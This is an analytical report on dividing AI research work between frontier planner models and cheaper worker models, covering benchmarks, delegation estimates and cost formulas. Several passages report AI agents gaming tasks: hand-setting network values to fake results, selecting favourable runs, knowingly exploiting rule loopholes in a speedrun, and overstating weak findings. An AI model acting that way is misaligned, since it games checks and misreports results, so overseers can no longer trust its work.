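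The experts didn't invent anything under these conditions either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified an existing method. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for inventing a method to be worthwhile, so TasteVal may mostly measure how quickly a designer finds a good combination of known ideas. A lot of AI research is that kind of work, but a high score isn't evidence that a model can come up with a new method. There's little point in giving that task to a cheap model until a frontier model has shown that it can do it.

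TasteVal's tasks are also unusual in giving every submission a quick, reliable score. In a separate test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the data for calculating it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts also didn't have to do the harder version.

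Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 both built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. A weak planner may therefore do particularly badly when it has to decide what to measure as well as which experiment to run.

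### Picking which experiment to run

A planner can propose many more experiments than it can run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can choose among them before running any. The agent in the study works on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks from published papers, with 24 hours on one processor for each task. It normally writes a new version of its code, runs it, and builds on the best version so far. In the modified agent, the model writes 15 versions at each step, compares them in a knockout tournament, and runs only the winner.

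Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model with 27 billion parameters, both writes the versions and judges the tournament. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the tournament raised its average score from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the model run five-minute pilot experiments before most choices raised the score to 0.729. An agent that could run all 15 versions without using up its time budget and keep the best would have scored 0.748, so the tournament achieved about 40% of the possible gain, and adding pilots achieved about 70%. With or without pilots, the tournament agent reached the original agent's 24-hour score in around 15 hours.

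The gains aren't uniform. On a randomly chosen task, an attempt using either method has about a 59% chance of beating one without it, and the lower end of the confidence interval is barely above 50%.

Foster and colleagues also tested larger models on 1,000 pairs of solutions from earlier runs. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the more promising solution in 65% to 67% of pairs. Having another model weigh all three opinions raised accuracy to 69%. Even a short pilot experiment helped considerably more than combining opinions from these expensive models. An agent running on GPT-5 reached 78.5% with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84% with four hours.

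This is encouraging for cheap models, since running a small pilot takes less judgment than predicting the result. But Foster and colleagues didn't test the 27-billion-parameter model on those pairs, so we don't know how much worse it is as a judge. Stronger models seem to predict better. In TasteVal's data, the naive guess is that the next experiment will score the same as the last. Newer models have closed about half the gap between that guess and the limit set by random variation.

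Pilots can also mislead. Choices became much worse when agents saved time by removing the learning-rate schedule, because the full versions relied on it. In the learning-rate project, a five-minute run would compress the whole schedule into a few hundred steps. A cheap worker could use that run to check whether the code crashes, but probably not to tell which schedule is better.

### A small planner with a frontier coder

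The company Inherent reversed the usual arrangement by putting the small model in charge. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to direct GPT-5.5, which writes and runs code through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They call the trained model Faraday.

Faraday's job is to replicate a figure from a published paper. It receives the paper with the figure removed, and has one hour and a seventh of an H200 GPU. Most original experiments are far too large for that, so Faraday has to work out what it can shrink without changing the experiment's point. Another AI judge scores the result on the figure, the paper's claim, the method, the use of compute and whether the agent cheated.

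Before training, the small model was the weakest planner in the comparison, even though GPT-5.5 wrote its code. After training on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of tasks from papers on AI for science, a field its training hadn't covered. Its average score on those tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues also had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using feedback from earlier attempts, but this hardly narrowed the gap.

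A replication of a paper on recurrent neural networks shows what Faraday's training added. When the network failed to learn, the coding agent began setting its values by hand to produce the right output. Faraday stopped the agent and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5 on its own pushed the network toward the expected behavior and then selected a favorable version. In another case, Faraday ran each experiment five times and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt ran each one once.

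The scores depend heavily on the AI judge. On a sample of difficult cases, its rankings correlated at only 0.19 with those of human experts, though the experts' rankings correlated at just 0.30 with each other. People preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 comparisons, but Falck and colleagues chose those comparisons because the judge had given Faraday a large advantage. They acknowledge that this result can't establish whether people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

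Faraday is good evidence that a small model can learn to supervise research when it has a paper to follow. The paper supplies the question, the method and the expected claim, which a planner on a new project has to work out. Faraday also doesn't show that this saves money, because every attempt still uses a frontier model for the coding. Without special training, the same small model would be a bad choice of planner.

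### Writing and running the code

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the central question of a different unpublished paper. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

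The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the code for every result in their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found the cause and fixed it. People had to fix one bug in the harness, but the agents solved every other technical problem. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

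That settles whether a frontier model can do the engineering, at least for projects of this size. The best direct evidence for a cheaper model comes from Foster and colleagues' agent before they added the tournament. Qwen3.6-27B wrote and debugged all the training code with no starter code, and scored 0.684. However, it had a clear score to aim for and could throw away versions that failed. In the tests on ordinary software, cheap models could also write code if the brief was specific and someone caught the mistakes.

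A task can have a clear score and still be too hard for some models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models tried to beat the human record for training an image classifier quickly, using 100 million tokens each. Fable cut the time from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds by reducing the resolution of the images. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both expensive models, found no improvement. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do a lot of regrading to separate the real gain from those that relied on loopholes.

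On a task with a score, a cheap worker could at least try many settings, since failed attempts cost little and the score shows which settings worked. But someone has to protect the score from tampering, and the plan should allow for the easy improvements running out.

### Interpreting and writing up the results

Both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed badly, with the original authors rating one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too early and presented the weak negative results as findings.

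For the personas paper, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. For the other paper, the agent tested six statistics of its own design, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half of its budget for model calls.

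The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, but the criticism didn't help much. The reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. They also gave serious and minor objections similar weight. A team could use a worker model to find faults, but the planner still has to recognize which ones require starting again. Since both papers were poor, the study also can't show whether those reviewers would recognize a good one.

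The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models released since then might do better, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

TasteVal found a smaller version of the same weakness in a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The planner can make this practice a rule in the document it writes before training, and a cheap worker can then apply it. It is much harder to write a rule for deciding whether the whole comparison was worth making.

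The agents also wrote badly. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the reviewers found them dense and difficult to follow. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. Software or a cheap model can check the page count and flag missing figures and numbers that don't match the logs. The planner needs to write the argument, and on this evidence a person should edit it heavily.

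### Dividing up a research project

No published study seems to have varied both the planner and the worker within a machine-learning research task. TasteVal varied the designer but kept Opus 4.8 as the coder. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday mostly with a weaker coder, GPT-5.4 mini, and found that it did better with a stronger one, but the planner was always small. A frontier planner with cheap coders, the arrangement most likely to save money, still hasn't been properly tested on research.

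TasteVal shows that separating design from coding needn't hurt the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when one copy designed and another coded. But the divided version cost $190 per attempt instead of $101, partly because it included monitors. A cheaper coder would have to make up that difference without wasting much computing on faulty runs. Repeating TasteVal with Opus 5.5 as the designer and Haiku 5.5 as the coder would be a good test of whether it can.

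Until someone does, the assignments below have to combine the research tests with evidence from coding and search. Like Epoch AI's task list, the table splits a stage wherever its parts differ in difficulty. "Keep" means the frontier planner does the work itself, and "review" means checking the work in proportion to how serious a mistake would be.

| Task | Can a frontier model do it? | Can a cheaper model do it? | Assignment |
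|---|---|---|---|
| Searching papers, code and old logs | Yes | Yes, in coding and search tests | Delegate |
| Starting, watching and restarting runs | Yes | Probably, going by software tests | Delegate |
| Collecting results and checking format | Yes | Probably, and software can check the output | Delegate |
| Writing code for a fully specified experiment | Yes | Yes, if a test or score exposes mistakes | Delegate with review |
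| Running pilots to compare ideas | Yes | Yes, on tasks with a clear score | Delegate with review |
| Tuning a method against a fixed score | Yes, but it may exploit loopholes | For the easier gains | Delegate with review |
| Replicating a published result | Often, at small scale | After special training, with a frontier coder | Delegate with review if such a model is available, otherwise keep |
| Designing the main experiments | Yes, if the problem and score are clear | Yes, but with several times as much computing | Keep, unless the experiments are very cheap |
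| Interpreting ambiguous results | Unreliably | No direct test | Keep, and have a person check |
| Writing the paper's argument | Poorly in the two projects tested | No direct test | Keep, and have a person edit |
| Choosing the problem | Little better than chance at matching experts | No measurable difference | Keep, and have a person decide |
| Inventing a new method | Not in TasteVal | Not in TasteVal | Keep, and have a person lead |

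## Estimating how much of AI research labour can be delegated

The tasks that cheap workers can take over range from a ten-minute search to weeks of debugging, so a list of them doesn't show how much labor they add up to. An estimate also needs the hours that each stage takes:

`delegated share = Σ h_i f_i / Σ h_i`

Here h_i is the time a skilled person would need for stage i without AI, and f_i is the fraction of that time that cheap worker models can replace.

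### Where the hours go

Nobody seems to have published a proper time study of AI researchers. In *Automation of AI R&D*, which reports the eight interviews mentioned earlier, Owen (2024) calls such a study a natural next step. All eight participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital, but their accounts suggest these take little time. One participant described spending at least a month on variants of a single component, and another estimated that debugging takes roughly 70% of coding time.

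*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports actual hours, but only for one project, which was ten days of work on generating and evaluating multiple-choice questions. The researcher spent about 80 hours: 42 on building and operating the pipeline, 12 on evaluation design and statistics, 8 on framing the problem, and the rest on interpretation and other work. Language models already wrote the questions, so these hours measure the work left for a person after some delegation, not how a project without AI would divide.

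### A low and a high estimate

The table below applies the formula to a hypothetical project that would take a skilled person 100 hours. The hours are assumptions that fit Owen's interviews, and the fractions are judgments based on the tests of coding, search and research described earlier.

| Stage | Hours | Low | High | What the high figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers, code and old logs | 10 | 30% | 70% | The planner can rely on most of the workers' summaries |
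| Choosing the problem | 5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Designing experiments | 10 | 0% | 10% | Workers can fill in routine settings |
| Writing code | 25 | 20% | 80% | Briefs can define most of the code, and tests can check it |
| Running and debugging | 30 | 40% | 80% | Workers can find many bugs that don't cause a crash |
| Interpreting results | 10 | 0% | 10% | Workers can do the standard plots and statistics |
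| Writing up | 10 | 10% | 30% | Workers can draft the methods section |
| Total | 100 | 21% | 56% | |

Coding and debugging account for 27 of the 35 points between the low and high totals. The low figures are probably more accurate for work on a new method that nobody can specify in advance, and the high figures for changes to a well-tested training script.

The share of labour that can be delegated also depends on the mix of work. For an exploratory project that spends 15 hours on each of the first six stages and 10 on writing up, the same fractions give a range of about 15% to 40%. For an engineering-heavy project that spends 35 hours on code, 40 on running and debugging, and 5 on each of the other stages, the range is 25% to 66%. The lowest and highest of these estimates differ more than fourfold, so a single percentage for "AI research" would be misleading.

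Owen's participants disagreed even more. When Epoch AI asked what would follow if AI could carry out well-defined experiments, one said it would automate 60% of their time, while another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Saving two days in three months, for example, would be about 3%. They were predicting the effect of AI in general, not of cheap models.

The table also leaves out meetings. If meetings took 12% of total time and worker models could do none of that work, the range would fall to 18–49%.

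An estimate of how much research labour can be delegated depends partly on whether it counts work on failed ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of its most active contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement in speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. An estimate based only on the successful ideas would leave out a lot of coding and testing, which are among the easier tasks to delegate. Counting the failures could therefore raise the delegated share, though counting the thinking that produced the ideas would lower it.

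One of Owen's participants objected that writing the code for something new shows people every decision they have to make, and that they need this knowledge when a result looks wrong. If a worker writes the code, the planner or the researcher may have to spend some of the saved hours learning what it did.

### Token shares and labor shares

Workers used more than 90% of the tokens in most of Cursor's runs. To convert a token share T into a labor share, one needs t, the number of tokens the workers use per hour of human labor they replace, divided by the same figure for the planner:

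`labor share = T / (T + t (1 − T))`

If workers use 90% of the tokens (T = 90%), their share of the labour depends on t, the ratio of worker to planner tokens per hour of labour. Their share is 90% when t is 1, 50% when t is 9 and 31% when t is 20. In the invented learning-rate project, the workers used 7.5 million tokens per hour of labour and the planner used 1.25 million, so t is 6 and the workers' share of the labour is 60%.

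In practice, t is probably well above 1. Workers read whole files and long logs, while a planner may use a few thousand tokens to choose an experiment that a person would have thought about for a day. A worker that fails three times before succeeding also uses more tokens without replacing any more labour.

Coding tokens cover only part of a job. *Time Warp* (2025) surveyed 484 software developers at Microsoft in mid-2024. According to DX's *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays*, they spent 11% of their week on coding and 9% on debugging. If worker models took over 90% of both, that would be only 18% of the week. AI researchers may well spend more of their time on code, but that time still limits how much of their work can be delegated this way.

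Checking AI output uses up some of the time that delegation saves. In the surveys for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers reported that they spent less time on most tasks when they used an AI assistant, and more time only on reviewing code.

Agents also do work that people would otherwise have skipped. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers and software engineers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. Token counts and hours saved therefore overstate how much the dashboard contributes to the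 research.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven respondents who gave very high estimates of value. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### What Anthropic's figures show

AI companies publish a lot about how much code their models write, but none seems to have published how it divides its own research between frontier models and cheaper ones. The available figures combine all the models, so they can at most provide context for estimating the cheaper models' share.

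Anthropic has published the most on this question. The company says Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

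A simple calculation shows how a large share of the code can produce a modest gain. If AI takes over a share s of the labor and needs no time to do it, the remaining work takes 1 − s as long, so

`speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)`

If writing code is 25% of the labour and AI does 80% of it, AI does 20% of all the labour and the work goes 1.25 times as fast. A fourfold speed-up would require AI to do 75% of all the labour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a reported fourfold gain at Anthropic in roughly this way, as equivalent to every technical employee working four hours for each hour they work now, and considers it very unlikely.

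In September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Part of the evidence came from five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR had ten business days of access for these tests, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

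Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026) states that the model is far from substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and the company describes the outside tests as consistent with that conclusion.

METR also ran a deeper study inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is compatible with Anthropic's September statement.

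METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

One cannot infer the share of research labour delegated to AI from a doubled rate of progress alone, because the share depends on how progress scales with labour. If progress were proportional to labour, doubling it would mean that AI did half the work. If progress grew only with the square root of labour, because computing is also scarce, AI would have to do three quarters of the work to double progress. Neither estimate would show how much of that work a cheap model could have done.

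### When experiments cost more than models

Suppose a project spends $800 on GPUs and $200 on a frontier model. Cheap worker models then take over the searching, testing and log reading, which cuts the model bill by 62%, to $76. Delegent saved about the same proportion on its longest coding tasks. The project's total cost falls by 12%, from $1,000 to $876.

If delegation also leads to weaker decisions, the project may need more experiments. The saving disappears when their cost reaches $124:

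`extra experiments at break-even = (200 − 76) / 800 = 15.5%`

If the extra experiments also need their share of model calls, the limit is about 14%. In a project with twelve equally expensive training runs, two wasted runs would cost more than the saving, as would one hour of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun.

Delegation may increase the number of experiments the project needs, depending on which tasks the planner delegates. A worker that finds a file or restarts a crashed run has little influence on which experiments come next, so the 12% saving is fairly safe. The saving is less certain if the worker also designs the experiments.

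Say that $30 of the original $200 pays for the frontier model to design the experiments. Replacing it with a free model would save $30 at most. If E is the cost of the experiments with the frontier designer, D the saving from a cheaper designer, and y the fraction of extra experiments that the cheaper one needs, the frontier model should keep the design whenever

`y E > D`

| Extra experiments with the cheaper designer | Keep the frontier designer if experiments cost more than |
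|---|---|
| 5% | $600 |
| 33% | $90 |
| 300% | $10 |

The lower two rows correspond to results from TasteVal, where Claude Opus 5.0 needed about a third more compute at medium effort than at maximum effort, and GLM 5.3 needed about four times as much as Opus 5.5. Those ratios are uncertain, but only a large error in them could change the decision for an $800 set of experiments.

A cheap designer makes more sense if each experiment costs a few cents, as when a team tests different prompts on a small model, because the team can afford to waste most of its attempts. The calculation holds only if a weak designer eventually gets to the same result. If it settles on a wrong conclusion, the later work that relies on that conclusion will probably cost far more than the $30.

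### How much work needs the frontier model

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the calls an agent makes should go to small models, meaning models that can run on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, that meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Most calls in an agent are repetitive and narrow, such as choosing a tool and producing a command in the right format. A small model trained for that one format can do this reliably, and serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

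Agents also produce data that can be used to train their replacements. Belcak and colleagues propose recording an agent's calls, grouping similar ones, training a small model on each group, and then repeating the process. They suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for training.

Belcak and colleagues respond to two main objections to using small specialized models. The first is that larger models generally understand language better, even on narrow tasks. They reply that a well-designed agent breaks a problem into parts so simple that the broader understanding adds little. The second is that a provider can keep one large general model busy more easily than many small specialized ones, which could cancel the savings. They concede that this depends on the case.

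Belcak and colleagues' reply to the first objection assumes that something can break the problem up well. They allow for a large model in that role, with small ones beneath it, so their position is compatible with a frontier planner. Their claim is also about the number of calls, and a small model could handle 95% of the calls in a research project while the other 5% contained most of the difficult thinking.

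The training method for worker models suits some research tasks far better than others. A lab that restarts hundreds of runs a week will soon have 10,000 examples of restarts. If each project involves five major design decisions, the lab would need 2,000 projects to collect as many examples of design decisions, and it often wouldn't know which decisions had been good.

Cursor's Lin makes a similar case for coding, arguing that cheap worker models can follow instructions once a frontier planner has removed the ambiguity.

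The case for keeping the central work with the frontier model is that judgment, rather than the amount of labor, limits progress. One of Owen's participants pointed out that a bad choice of topic affects the whole project, however well the researchers carry it out. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering and still produced two papers that reviewers rejected.

When computing for experiments is scarce, a better choice of the next experiment would be worth much more than another thousand hours of cheap labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human. The companies would have 900 times as much intellectual labour, but the interviews suggested that computing for experiments would probably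 still be a bottleneck.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because judgment matters less when experiments are quick and have a reliable score. For a sweep of learning rates on a small model, Belcak and colleagues are probably right that small models can do nearly all of the work. For a run that occupies a thousand processors, the best available judgment is worth paying for because it costs little compared with a wasted run, even if small models make most of the calls.

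How much of the work a planner can specify in advance remains in dispute. If each result changes what the next brief should include, cheap workers can still gather evidence, but the frontier model has to do more of the thinking.

### How the share changes over time

The share of a fixed list of tasks that cheap models can do should keep rising. GLM 5.3, a second-tier model, already designs experiments about twice as efficiently as the leading model of a year earlier. Frontier models are also quickly getting better at handling unclear instructions, and cheaper models tend to make the same gains later. According to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

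But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that the list of tasks doesn't stay fixed. Once cheap worker models can tune a training script, researchers have less reason to do it themselves and can take on something harder. Some tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarizing results, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways.

Suppose cheap worker models can do 30% of this year's research labour and, a year later, 60% of the same work. If half of next year's hours go to new tasks, and the models can do only 10% of those, the delegated share will rise only to 35%, even though the models can do twice as much of the original work.

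Records get harder to beat over time, and contributors had already found most of the easy improvements when METR tested six AI models on the speedrun. The agents started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 each, but The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. Cheap worker models might have helped much more with the first ten records.

More efficient frontier models can also reduce the benefit of delegation. When Claude Opus 5.5 worked alone in the Delegent tests, it needed far fewer steps than GPT-6.1 Sol, so using workers cut its bill by a smaller fraction. Greater efficiency lowers the workers' share of tokens and dollars, and some subtasks may no longer be worth briefing a worker on, but a person would still need the same number of hours to do them.

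For these reasons, an estimate should come with a date and a list of the tasks it covers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that progress is becoming harder to measure. A lab could still learn a lot from two figures. The share of a fixed list of tasks that cheap models can do would show how the models' abilities change over time. The share of the current year's work that they actually do would show how much research the lab can get from its budget.

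### Why the gain is limited, and what could make it recur

At any one time, there is a limit to how much delegation can raise labor per dollar. In the $1,000 project, cutting the model bill from $200 to $76 provides 2.6 times as much model labor per dollar. If the workers were free and the planner's bill were the same proportion as in Delegent's longest tasks, that would rise to about 3 times, but the whole project would still cost $866 because the experiments cost $800. Even if every model were free, the same budget would pay for only 1.25 times as many projects.

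The model bill can keep falling if each generation of workers takes over more of the planner's work. If workers are free and the planner's part of the bill falls from $66 to $33 and then to $17, the labour per dollar spent on models roughly doubles each time, but the cost of the whole project falls by only 4% and then 2%.

The overall gain can recur only if experiments also become cheaper, which research sometimes achieves. For example, the 82 improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun made training 33 times as fast. If a similar improvement cut the $800 of experiments to $24, delegation would lower the project's total from $224 to $100, a saving of 55% instead of 12%. But the team might respond by training larger models, and then GPUs would account for most of the cost again.

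The savings could also pay for research that improves the workers. In the example, $1,000 buys 14% more research after delegation. If that extra research produced a further gain of 7%, then 3.5%, and so on, the total gain would level off at around 30%. If each gain instead led to another at least as large, growth would continue until something else became scarce. Nobody has measured which case better describes cheap workers. METR's estimate for Anthropic can't be used to tell, because it covers all of the company's models and includes gains unrelated to AI.
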